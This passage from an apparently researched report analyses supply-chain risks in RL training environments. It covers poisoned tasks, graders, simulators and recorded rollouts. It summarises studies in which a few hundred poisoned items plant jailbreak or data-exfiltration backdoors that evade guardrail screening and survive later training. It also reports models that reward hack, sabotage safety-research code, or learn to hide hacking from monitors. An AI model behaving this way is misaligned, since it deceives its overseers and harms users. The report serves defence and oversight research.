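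The effect of changing a reference solution depends on how the developer uses it. In the Harbor format, the solution is optional and only confirms that the task works, so changing it would not directly affect the model. But in one of Barber and Denain's examples, a spreadsheet task, the grader compares the model's output with the reference solution, so whoever writes the solution decides what counts as correct. A developer may also train the model to imitate the reference solution.

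Recorded rollouts give a supplier the most direct influence, because the model copies them in supervised fine-tuning. Turing had experts work through its tasks by hand, recorded their tool calls, evidence, reasoning notes and conclusions, and sells the recordings for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers trailing the leaders tend to be more interested in fine-tuning, since large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. A corrupt supplier of recordings may therefore have more influence at those companies than at OpenAI or Anthropic.

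The remaining part, the environment's code, is the only one that can threaten the developer's computers as well as the model. Vendors often deliver an environment as a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs to run, so the developer's machines execute code that the vendor wrote. If the container is poorly isolated, malicious code might read other files on those machines or interfere with the training software, as in other software supply-chain attacks.

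How much such code can reach depends on the environment's design. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used set of training tools, describes agents that run outside the container and send commands into it, so the container does not need to hold the model or the training program. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, an environment on its hub is instead a Python package with its own list of other packages to install. The package includes the reward function. Unless the buyer isolates it, this code probably runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it.

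*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* gives some reason to worry about software components. It describes a backdoor, planted by tampering with one component of a reinforcement learning system, that survived complete retraining of the model. The experiments used deep reinforcement learning agents rather than language models, and nobody has reported a vendor's container being used this way against a commercial developer.

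Developers have strengthened the barriers that isolate their systems in 2026, mostly because they worried about what their own models might do. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a move to offline, isolated environments for its most advanced models. These barriers should also make it harder for a vendor's code to send out stolen information or receive new instructions. They would not stop a grader from rewarding wrong answers, because assigning rewards is that code's normal job.

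### Limits on a vendor's power

Vendors do not normally have access to the weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Mechanize says that it builds environments and leaves the training to AI developers. A vendor can run existing models on its tasks, as Turing and Mercor do, but this does not show it how the developer's next model is learning. An attacker at a vendor would probably not know whether the attack had worked until that model was released.

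The attacker would also know little about the training process. Vendors often don't know how a customer uses a task, and they have no obvious way to learn which other tasks accompany it or what training comes later.

Vendors know a good deal about what developers want. A job advertisement by Idler, a San Francisco startup that builds coding environments, promises engineers direct access to AI researchers at leading developers. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic sometimes gives new vendors tips on building environments. Max Fenkell of Scale AI points out in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that training data reveals the priorities of the developer that ordered it. That knowledge would help an attacker write tasks the developer will accept, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will learn from them.

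The number of tasks also limits how much one contractor can change. Foody said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. A contractor who finished one task a week would write about four of those, or less than 0.01%. This limit doesn't apply to the vendor itself, which would supply all 50,000.

Developers can also withdraw tasks. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems during the April freeze and put them back only once they were fixed. Developers can also undo training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environments. The same response would work against a poisoned task, but only if someone noticed its effects.

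A developer can also stop buying from vendors. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an anonymous commentator who had heard from people in the data industry that Anthropic had paused purchases from vendors because their products were so flawed. Anthropic has confirmed pausing some of its riskier environments, but the report about purchases is secondhand.

### What extends a vendor's reach

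The simplest way for a vendor to have more influence is to sell the same product to several customers. Foody said Mercor had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to more than one buyer, and that newer AI companies are the most likely to choose them. Mercor has dedicated teams for each of its most important customers. This separation protects trade secrets and should also limit how many developers a single dishonest contractor can reach.

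The largest developers sometimes share suppliers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one company was connected to security incidents at all three developers. That company supplied tests rather than training tasks, but training vendors can also have overlapping customers.

A vendor also has more influence when the buyer has little other training material. Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, on 1,800 of its own tasks using about $500,000 of computing power. The model's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and it also improved on some tests outside the dataset. Foody presented these results as a sales argument, and they don't measure poisoning. But they suggest that a vendor has far more influence over a company that adapts an existing model with only that vendor's dataset than over a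 leading developer, because no other suppliers' tasks dilute the vendor's own.

Subcontracting adds people whom the developer did not choose. The developer's contract is with the vendor, which may be the only party that knows who the subcontractors are. Even the vendor may not know much about them if it found them through another firm. Some subcontractors work overseas, like the programmers who copy websites, and OpenTrain's advertisement was open to applicants worldwide, though living abroad does not make someone untrustworthy.

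AI models now write a large share of the tasks. Mechanize's engineers spend most of their time directing coding agents because the company considers writing code by hand too slow. Foody also wants Mercor's experts to use AI models, but not for everything. He thinks a leading model asked to write grading criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them wrong. Other companies forbid using AI models for some kinds of work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for it.

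An AI model that writes tasks is in effect another supplier. Any hidden flaw or bias it has could end up in the tasks, even if every person involved is honest. No one is known to have poisoned a developer's model this way. A more ordinary problem is that contractors may approve files they haven't read closely, which makes it harder to tell later whether a person added something to them on purpose.

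If an environment runs on the vendor's servers, the developer loses one of the main protections of having it delivered. The vendor could change a simulated website after the developer had approved it, show different pages on different days, and observe what the model did there. It isn't clear how often developers train this way. They can't do so in a fully offline system like the one OpenAI describes, and Anthropic would have to make an exception to its block on outbound traffic. Downloaded environments can have a milder version of the problem. If an environment installs other packages each time it starts, and nobody has fixed their versions, the code that runs in June may differ from the code someone reviewed in May.

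People can contribute to open collections without a contract. Prime Intellect's Will Brown told Sequoia Capital that an environment from such a collection can be used not only for testing and reinforcement learning but also to generate new training data or copy a larger model's abilities into a smaller one. A flaw could therefore affect several of these uses. It would be especially hard to notice if a company trained and tested a model with the same faulty grader, because the model would score well on the test. But anyone can inspect an open environment, which is how outsiders found the leaks in Xiaomi's. Buyers of a private environment have to rely on the vendor's reviewers and their own.

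### A dishonest contractor, a dishonest vendor and a hacked one

How much each of these factors matters depends on who is responsible for the tampering. A contractor might take a bribe, a vendor's owners might decide to cooperate with a government, or a hacker might break into an honest company.

| Part of the delivery | Dishonest contractor | Dishonest vendor | Hacker inside an honest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
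| Instruction and reference solution | Own tasks | All tasks | Tasks in any system the hacker can edit |
| Simulated world | Material the contractor drafts | All of it | Same as above |
| Grader | Often, for own tasks | All graders and shared grading code | Same as above |
| Recorded rollouts | Own recordings | All recordings | Same as above |
| Container and shared software | Rarely | All of it | Only with access to the vendor's build systems |
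| Copy already at the developer | No | Only through updates or hosting | Only through updates or hosting |

Job advertisements and vendors' own descriptions support most of the contractor's column. The other two columns are inferences from how vendors work, because no vendor has published a list of who can edit what.

Dishonest contractors have the narrowest reach, and their work has to pass review by other people. They have a better chance of succeeding if they are also reviewers. A reviewer who can't edit a task might still approve a bad one, so a contractor and a reviewer working together could get past a check designed to catch either of them alone. Mechanize's system, in which one engineer handles a task almost from start to finish, gives that engineer more control than most contractors have, but it also makes the person responsible easy to identify.

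A dishonest vendor can alter any part of its product and also controls the evidence about it. Its owners could skip a review, write a false report of it or delete an entry from the edit history. They could also deliver a clean version to one customer and an altered version to another. The developer would then have to rely on its own inspection of the files, its own transcripts and the model's behavior. The owners still have a reason not to do any of this, as Hovde argued, because a good reputation is valuable to them.

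A hacker's powers depend on the kind of access they have, and being able to read files is not enough to poison anything. A hacker who takes over a contractor's account can do roughly what the contractor can. One who can edit the vendor's main store of tasks could reach as many files as the vendor's owners can, but honest employees might notice edits that none of them had made. A change made after delivery won't reach the developer until the vendor sends an update.

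Draganov's argument about bribery covers anyone at a vendor, but how much a bribed person could change would depend heavily on their role. A part-time contractor could alter a few tasks, while an engineer who maintains the shared grading code could affect thousands, possibly for several developers, without owning the vendor or hacking anything.

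## How much tampering it takes to change a model

A contractor who finishes one task a week could alter about 50 tasks in a year, while a vendor's owners could alter thousands. Whether either is enough depends on how much of the training material an attacker has to poison. Several research groups have measured this in experiments with language models, and between about 100 and a few hundred poisoned items were usually enough to plant a simple backdoor. But the models were far smaller than the ones OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell, and so were the training sets.

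### Poisoned tasks with an honest grader

The experiment in *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a vendor's position. The researchers started with 8,000 math problems, 10,000 programming problems and 13,000 science questions, all with answers that a program can check. They added 200 poisoned tasks to each set, 1.5% to 2.5% of the original number, and trained models on the result with GRPO. They did not change the grader, which scored every answer accurately.

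The planted backdoor was a jailbreak that made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse whenever the trigger was present. In a poisoned task, the model could normally earn points only if it both complied with a harmful request and gave the right answer. Models with safety training still comply now and then if someone makes the same request many times. These rare attempts got the high scores, so training made them more common. A grader can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows, but that limit gives little protection against behavior that safety training has made rare without removing it.

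The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded with the trigger present, for models trained on the math problems.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After training with 200 poisoned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1 | 13.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9 | 15.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1 | 11.2 | 64.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6 | 25.7 | 73.2 |
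| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0 | 10.7 | 75.7 |

The science and programming sets gave similar results, from 60.5% to 76.3%. Across all 15 combinations of model and subject, the average rose from 14% before training to 69% after. Guo and colleagues put the average increase at 73%, which is more than these figures seem to support.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the change. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored within one point of cleanly trained ones on safety, and within 1.5 points on the subject they had practiced. The backdoor also worked on kinds of harmful requests absent from the poisoned tasks. On two collections of such requests, one about misuse of agents and one about malicious code, the success rate rose to about 2.8 times its earlier level. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters complied 84% of the time, and slightly more often when its reasoning was long.

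The researchers selected the 200 tasks from a larger pool, so 200 arbitrary tasks might not work as well. When they left out one step of the selection, the success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. The selection didn't require access to the model in training, so lack of access would not have prevented a vendor from doing it.

The method's trigger is a long set of instructions, which the researchers concede makes it easier to detect. They have shown only that the method can make a model generally willing to comply with harmful requests. A vendor who wanted a model to write insecure code for certain customers, or to favor a particular person, would need another method, and it is hard to estimate from this experiment how many tasks that would take.

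### Poisoned recordings

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on recorded examples, takes fewer poisoned items than reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues found that on the smallest Qwen model, 50 poisoned fine-tuning examples had about the same effect as 200 poisoned reinforcement learning tasks (67% and 69%). Training on human preferences was the hardest of the three to poison because the attacker had to corrupt both the data and the model that scores the answers.

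Even with 200 examples, however, the fine-tuned backdoor worked on only 39% of unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, compared with 82% for the one planted through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's ordinary safety score from 33.6 to 25.5, which a developer might notice, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 32.1. Two defenses designed for backdoors cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to below 30% but left the other's at about 60%. The researchers think that fine-tuning makes a model memorize particular request-answer pairs, while reinforcement learning changes how it chooses a response.

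In one attack in *Malice in Agentland*, the attacker poses as a data provider and sells recordings of an agent at work. Researchers at ServiceNow, the Mila institute and two Quebec universities tested this in two settings, one where an agent handles orders and returns for a retailer's customers and one where it browses websites. Some of the recordings contained a trigger, followed by an extra step in which the agent sent a user's private information or goals to an outside server. The attacker's aim was for a model trained on the recordings to copy this step whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally.

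The retail agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, leaked far more often after a small increase in poisoned recordings. With 40 poisoned recordings among 4,000, it never leaked. With 80 it leaked in 1% of test tasks, and with 100 in 97%. A jump this steep probably depends on details of the training run, so the exact numbers might not hold for another model or trigger. The web agent learned from about 45,000 single steps, each pairing what the agent saw with what it did. The smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225, and 454 produced leaks 99% of the time.

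The experiments do not agree on whether larger models are easier to poison. With 200 poisoned recordings, the retail agent leaked in 47% of tasks when it had 3 billion parameters and in 99.7% when it had 7, 14 or 32 billion. But Guo and colleagues' backdoor became slightly less effective as the Qwen models grew. All the models tested were far smaller than leading ones.

The poisoned agents also did their normal work as well as agents trained on clean recordings, so a developer that judged the vendor's product by its effect on performance would have been satisfied. They performed well partly because the leak didn't interfere with the task. When the researchers instead trained the web agent to go to an attacker's website, it did so 69% of the time but finished only 5% of its tasks. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore has to choose a harmful action that doesn't stop the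 agent from doing its job.

The researchers then screened the recordings before training with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognize harmful content. The most sensitive one caught 7.5% of the poisoned web steps and 7.8% of the poisoned retail recordings. It also flagged 9.3% of the clean web steps and 51.8% of the clean retail recordings, where customers' addresses and credit card numbers triggered it. The other three caught between 0% and 4.3% of the poisoned data. Guardrails that monitored the trained agent as it worked didn't help much either.

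These general-purpose filters had trouble detecting the leak because many agents normally send data to a server, and whether that is harmful depends on what the user asked for. A reviewer who knows the task might do better.

### Tampering with the simulated world

In another experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, the researchers planted instructions in web pages and in a tool's output instead of altering the recordings. A strong model sometimes obeyed these instructions, and its mistakes ended up in the training data for a smaller model.

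In the retail setting, 200 of the 4,000 recordings (5%) were poisoned, and after training the smaller model followed the planted instructions every time. In the web setting, 1,242 of about 54,000 steps (2.3%) were poisoned, and the success rate was 92%. Before training, the smaller models already obeyed such instructions 17% of the time in the retail setting and 41% in the web setting.

Screening worked better here, at least on the web data. One guardrail model caught 69% of the poisoned steps without flagging any clean ones. But more than 370 poisoned steps would still have remained, and 225 had been enough for some effect in the earlier test. On the retail data, the best detection rate was 21%. A vendor that builds simulated websites could use this route without selling recordings, as long as the developer collects recordings in the vendor's environments.

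*Fox in the Henhouse* describes SCAB, an attack on older reinforcement learning agents, which are small programs that learn to play games or control robots from scratch. The attack used a supplied opponent that made only legal moves and corrupted 3% of the training data. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the agent's score by over 80%.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled the simulator but could not see or change the rewards. The attack, Daze, made the agent do badly after it ignored the trigger, so the victim's own correct rewards trained the agent to respond to it. The trigger appeared in 1% of time steps in three simulated movement tasks, where the backdoor worked 92% to 99% of the time, and in 0.3% of steps in four Atari games, where it worked at least 97% of the time. Without the trigger, the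 agents performed about as well as clean ones. The backdoor also carried over to two physical robots. One crashed at an intersection, and the other dropped a ball it was meant to deliver.

A developer that writes its own graders and buys only the simulated world could therefore still be at risk. The poisoning rates don't transfer well to language models. A game-playing agent starts with no learned behavior and typically trains for millions of steps, so if 0.3% of its experience is poisoned, it sees the trigger thousands of times.

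### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After using a vendor's product, a developer trains the model on many other things, which might gradually remove a backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* tests this with reinforcement learning. The researchers further trained the retail agent that had learned from 200 poisoned recordings, this time on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. After three passes through these tasks, the agent completed 45% of its test tasks, up from 35%, but its leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

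The reward provided no incentive to remove the backdoor. None of the clean tasks contained the trigger, so the agent never leaked anything during this stage. Even if it had, it could still have finished the task and received full reward.

More supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did not remove backdoors in these settings either. The researchers began with agents trained on very large doses of poisoned data, 25% or 50% of the training set. After thousands of clean examples, the leak rate was still above 90% for the retail agent and was 100% for the web agent. A detector that looks for suspicious changes in a model's weights flagged every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

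Results for programming agents were more encouraging. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made agents send out a file of passwords and other credentials. In models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, the backdoor worked every time at first, but after 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, respectively. Further reinforcement learning on 1,600 clean tasks barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is a single case. In a second test of the largest model, with the trigger near the start of the work, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and the researchers do not know why.

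It isn't clear why clean fine-tuning worked so much better on the programming agents, because the two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of clean data. In both studies, reinforcement learning left the backdoor mostly intact. A backdoor planted through a vendor's recordings could therefore survive later training, since developers usually fine-tune first and use reinforcement learning afterward.

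Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker could prepare the backdoor to last longer. With this preparation, 76% of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded after both stages of clean training. But their attacker supplies the whole model and can keep adjusting it before handing it over. A vendor that sells only tasks cannot adjust the model directly, so it would have to make the backdoor equally durable through the tasks alone.

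Safety training may not remove a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden behavior in AI systems, reviews earlier experiments in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make a model safer. In one experiment, researchers also tried adversarial training, which provokes the bad behavior in order to penalize it. This sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behavior better. The report also cites work in which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harm.

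### Harm without a trigger

A vendor could also damage a model without planting a trigger, by rewarding it for cheating. In a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training, where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat. It also began to behave badly in situations unlike the training tasks, for instance by sabotaging code for safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for that.

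Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), three researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether this also happens outside a developer's private systems. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they found some of the same effect, but the bad behavior was rare and the margins of error were wide. They also tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't come to associate cheating with being bad. They saw too few cases of bad behavior to say much about how well this countermeasure works.

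A saboteur could pass off a grader that rewards cheating as an ordinary mistake, and would not have to hide a trigger or write any examples of bad behavior. But the saboteur would have little control over what the model learned, and developers can find general bad behavior more easily than a backdoor that stays inactive during tests. The method is therefore more useful for damaging a competitor's model than for giving it a secret loyalty. The Anthropic study also does not show that a small number of bad graders is enough. Its model had many chances to cheat during training, which is very different from being trained on 200 bad graders among hundreds of thousands of good ones.

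Supplied examples can also change a model even when nothing is wrong with their content. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper of that name. They prompted one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on 10,000 of these lists, and it came to prefer owls too. Bad traits could spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the lists for suspicious numbers.

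The effect generally appeared only when the model generating the recordings and the model trained on them had the same starting point. A vendor that sells recordings of human experts therefore could not use it. A vendor that generates recordings with a model would need one that shares a starting point with the model its customer is training. This is much easier if the customer is adapting an openly available model than if the customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, whose original models no vendor has.

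*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a scoring mistake that affected Google's own training. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meant to discourage reward hacking, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The model instead learned to mention reward hacking less.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that, over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

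This case comes from one of the largest developers, but the run was small and "not part of any production model", according to the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so it isn't evidence about a full-sized production model. The penalty also presumably applied throughout the run, so the case doesn't show what a small amount of tampering would do. It does show that a plausible scoring rule can teach a model to be less open about what it is doing, and that a leading developer can cause this by accident. A vendor's grader could have the same effect if it had access to the model's reasoning. Developers can prevent this by giving graders only the finished work.

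### What one contract could hold

At the prices Barber and Denain collected, $200 to $2,000 a task, 200 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. A contract with one vendor is often worth six or seven figures per quarter, which in many cases would be enough to buy that many tasks.

| Amount spent | Tasks at $2,000 each | Tasks at $200 each | 200 tasks as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
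| $500,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 80% or 8% |
| $20 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2% or 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 500,000 | 5 million | 0.04% or 0.004% |

To poison 200 tasks in a $500,000 contract, a vendor would have to tamper with four out of every five if the tasks were expensive, which would be hard to conceal, but only one in 12 or 13 if they were cheap. The vendor might need to poison somewhat more than 200 in either case, because developers discard tasks that are too easy, too hard or broken.

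A single contractor would find it much harder, because someone who writes one task a week would need almost four years to produce 200, and the developer would probably have trained several models in that time. Poisoning through recordings is more achievable because fewer are needed, and a person who recorded one piece of work every working day would reach 100 in about five months. An engineer who maintains a vendor's shared code could alter 200 tasks in an afternoon, though Guo and colleagues' results suggest that tasks altered without careful selection would have much less effect.

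If a developer spent $1 billion in a year, the amount Anthropic reportedly discussed, 200 tasks would make up between 0.004% and 0.04% of its purchases. That is roughly 40 to 400 times smaller than the smallest share in Guo and colleagues' main results. To reach 2%, an attacker would have to poison $20 million worth of tasks, regardless of the price per task. A nine-person startup would have difficulty selling that much to one customer, but Mercor, which had revenue of $614 million in half a year, might not.

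Other developers train on much less. The same 200 tasks would have been 0.8% of the 24,667 GitHub coding tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2, about half the smallest share Guo and colleagues tested. They would have been 11% of the 1,800 tasks on which Mercor trained GLM 4.7. Even at a large developer, the share could be higher than the estimate based on the $1 billion figure, since the developer may split a year's purchases among several models and may use only some of those purchases in a single training run.

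### Whether the number or the share matters

One ordinary contract could be enough to plant a backdoor in a leading model if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned tasks. If it depends instead on the share of all training tasks that are poisoned, a small vendor poses little danger to a developer that buys half a million tasks.

The best evidence that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained each model on the 200 poisoned tasks alone and also on the same tasks mixed with thousands of clean ones. Mixing reduced the share of poisoned tasks from 100% to around 2%, but it produced a slightly stronger backdoor in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. When the researchers varied the number of clean tasks and kept the number of poisoned tasks the same, the attack worked about equally well.

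*Malice in Agentland* gives more mixed evidence on whether the number of poisoned items matters or their share of the training set. The web agent's training set had about 11 times as many items as the retail agent's. The web agent should therefore have needed about 11 times as many poisoned items if only the share mattered, and no more than the retail agent if only the number mattered. Judging by the doses at which each backdoor began to work or worked almost always, it needed between two and six times as many. This is weak evidence for any rule because the two agents differ in many other ways. The researchers compare their low threshold to a finding about the first stage of training, where the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the training set.

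At a leading developer's scale, the number of poisoned tasks alone may no longer decide the outcome. Guo and colleagues updated their models in batches of 256. If that means 256 tasks, an average batch from the math set contained about six poisoned ones, which all changed the model in the same direction. At a share of 0.04%, only about one batch in ten would contain a poisoned task, and at 0.004% about one in a hundred. Each small change would then have to persist through many clean updates before another poisoned task reinforced it.

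The experiments on later training suggest that a backdoor might survive even when the poisoned tasks are widely spaced, since clean reinforcement learning did little to weaken one. But those experiments began after the backdoor had formed, and nobody has shown that one can build up gradually from such widely spaced tasks. The number of passes through the data could also matter. Guo and colleagues went through their tasks five times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, so the model made 8,000 attempts at poisoned tasks. A developer whose model makes 64 or 128 attempts at each task could exceed that in a single pass.

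In post-training sets of up to about 13,000 tasks, the number of poisoned tasks seems to matter more than their share of the set. Nobody has published a test with hundreds of thousands of tasks. Such a test would keep the 200 poisoned tasks fixed and add clean ones until the backdoor stopped forming. With a leading model, a run on 500,000 tasks would cost about $1.2 billion, based on Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task. The same test on a small open model would cost far less, and a developer that already owns the tasks could run it without buying anything from a vendor.

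## How environments are checked before training

Guo and colleagues ran their own training, so no reviewer checked the 200 poisoned tasks before the models trained on them. Poisoned tasks from a vendor would have to get past the vendor's reviewers and then the developer's. Developers publish little about these checks, and most of it concerns tasks that don't work or that a model can cheat on. Some of the checks would probably also catch sabotage.

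### Testing whether a task works

Auriel Wright, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, complains that many vendors sell software that is effectively broken. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026), Wright describes a simulated sales database that returns records several minutes out of date. The model makes sensible decisions based on these records, loses points, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Another common fault is an environment that doesn't fully reset between rollouts, so the model gets credit or blame for something that happened in an earlier one. Such faults can ruin a training run, and researchers then discard the vendor's product.

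Vendors and developers can find many of these faults by having existing models attempt each task repeatedly. A task that no model ever solves may be impossible, which is partly why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum success rate of 2–3%. One founder told them that a task with no successes is a worry unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer (a "blind solve"). Another interviewee would keep some tasks that the model can't solve yet, because it may learn to solve them later in the same training run.

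The success rate measures how often the grader gives a high score, not what the model did to earn it. Checking it would expose a saboteur whose grader rejected all honest work, but Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks might well have passed this check. Before training, their models complied with 9% to 25% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Even if only some of those attempts also contained the right answer, many of the tasks would probably have had a success rate above 3%.

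Limits on task difficulty may help a little with security. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* describes small experiments in which tasks of medium difficulty were the most resistant to reward hacking. On tasks that were too hard, cheating became the main way for the model to improve its score. Removing nearly impossible tasks therefore removes some of those on which a model is most likely to learn a shortcut, whether or not somebody planted it. This works only if the developer doesn't count cheating as success when measuring difficulty.

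A blind solve is better protection because a person does the work properly. If that person gets no points, either the grader or the reference solution is wrong, and the vendor has a reason to look at both. A blind solve would miss a grader that accepts the correct solution but also gives points for something the solver would never think of doing.

*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a technical report on an open model from IQuest Research, describes an automated check of coding tasks. The company builds the tasks from GitHub repositories and industrial data, and its own model does much of the work. A judging agent checks that each task runs, that the answer hasn't leaked, and that the instruction, environment, reference solution and grader are consistent with one another. The reference solution must pass, and an attempt that does nothing must fail. The agent repairs defective tasks and rejects graders whose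 tests are too weak.

SWE-rebench used a similar rule. Such rules catch graders that reject correct work or accept anything. They are less useful against a dishonest author, who often writes both the reference solution and the grader and can easily make them agree.

### Testing whether a model can cheat

A task can work properly for an honest model and still reward a dishonest one. In one of Wright's examples, the grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, and the model learns to write the expected outputs into the program instead of fixing the bug. In another, a customer support agent earns points when a ticket's status changes to "resolved", so it learns to change the status without solving the customer's problem. Wright also mentions that in 2025 the research organization METR found a leading model locating the correct answer in the grader's memory and returning it.

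Vendors look for loopholes in a grader by trying to get a high score without doing the task, repairing the grader, and trying again. This check should catch familiar kinds of loopholes, whether accidental or planted. But a saboteur could write a grader that gives full marks only to models that complete the task and also do something else, and a tester looking for ways to avoid the task would have no reason to notice.

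IQuest has three layers of protection against cheating. It prepares the environment so that the answer isn't in it, restricts what the model can do while it works, and audits the finished rollouts.

To prepare a repair task, IQuest deletes the code's history after the task's starting point, because it may contain the human fix. For ProgramBench, a benchmark that IQuest also uses, it builds a new container with only the compiled program and its documentation, leaving out the original repository. Both methods work as well against sabotage as against accidents because they remove anything a vendor hid in that material, even if nobody recognizes it as a leak. Many environments evidently aren't cleaned this way, since Xiaomi's contained leaks.

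While the model works, IQuest limits the model's network access or intercepts its commands before they run. The company writes new blocking rules when it sees new kinds of cheating, and it tells the model when a command has been blocked so that the model can continue by legitimate means. Like the barriers around Anthropic's and OpenAI's training systems, network limits can hinder a vendor's code, but they don't stop a grader from rewarding the wrong thing.

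The audits use fixed rules and a judging model to check the commands, the tools' output and the submitted solution for cheating, such as opening hidden tests or changing the grading script. IQuest excludes confirmed cheating from training and can send doubtful cases for further review.

IQuest also determines what caused each failed attempt. If the model made the mistake, training uses the attempt. If the environment broke, training ignores the attempt, and if the grader is faulty, IQuest doesn't use it at all. This protects the model from the unreliable software Wright describes. However, a poisoned grader would run normally and return a plausible score, so it wouldn't look faulty.

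### Reading rollouts

Wright thinks nothing can replace reading what the model did. Her guide, *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, recommends reading ten rollouts with a ten-point checklist, which usually takes her about 90 minutes. Among other things, the reader checks whether a person could solve the task with only the information the model had, whether the model earned its score, whether it lost points because of a fault in the environment, and whether it did anything the reader has never seen before. In her example, a coding model exchanged 185 messages with its environment and passed all the tests it had written, but its solution failed the independent tests.

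Someone reading this way has a fair chance of noticing sabotage, such as the leaks of customers' details that the filters in *Malice in Agentland* rarely caught. Wright's last question is especially useful because it doesn't limit the reader to a list of known faults.

Checking every task by reading rollouts would take a lot of labor. Foody said a leading developer might buy 50,000 tasks from Mercor in a month. At nine minutes per rollout, reading one for each task would take 7,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 47 people. One rollout per task wouldn't be enough to find a behavior that appears in one attempt out of 64. Developers can read a sample, but if a saboteur altered 200 of the 50,000 tasks, a random sample of 100 would have only about a one in three chance of including any of them.

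Developers therefore use AI models to do most of the reading. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026), a summary of 13 of Anthropic's published model assessments, finds that the company consistently uses its best existing model to monitor the training rollouts of the next one. Anthropic began building these tools after it failed to notice until late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, tended to reward hack. They grew from a handful of automatic classifiers into a system that reviews every environment before and during training.

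By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and a person had to make the final decision about each one it flagged. Some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic has since rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment now needs a new certification before it can be used in another training run. Anthropic is also tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

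Although those flaws were accidents, reviewers could mistakenly dismiss a flag on a poisoned task in the same way. Reviewers who see many false alarms come to expect them, and the same people would review a poisoned task if it were flagged.

Reviewers sometimes find a fault only because the trained model fails. IQuest's model once made 35 errors in a single long task because it got the names and settings of its tools wrong. An agent built on the model traced such failures through 6,054 tool calls and found that the tool descriptions in some training records didn't match how those records used the tools. A well-made backdoor would not produce errors that reviewers could trace in this way.

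### Why a good task can teach something bad

All these checks test whether a task is solvable, whether its parts agree and whether a high score requires real work. A task can meet all three conditions and still change a model's behavior in unwanted ways. If the grader gives slightly more points to correct solutions with an extra feature, such as a coding habit, the model will learn the habit along with the skill. Scores will rise during training as expected, and the model will do better on tests of the skill.

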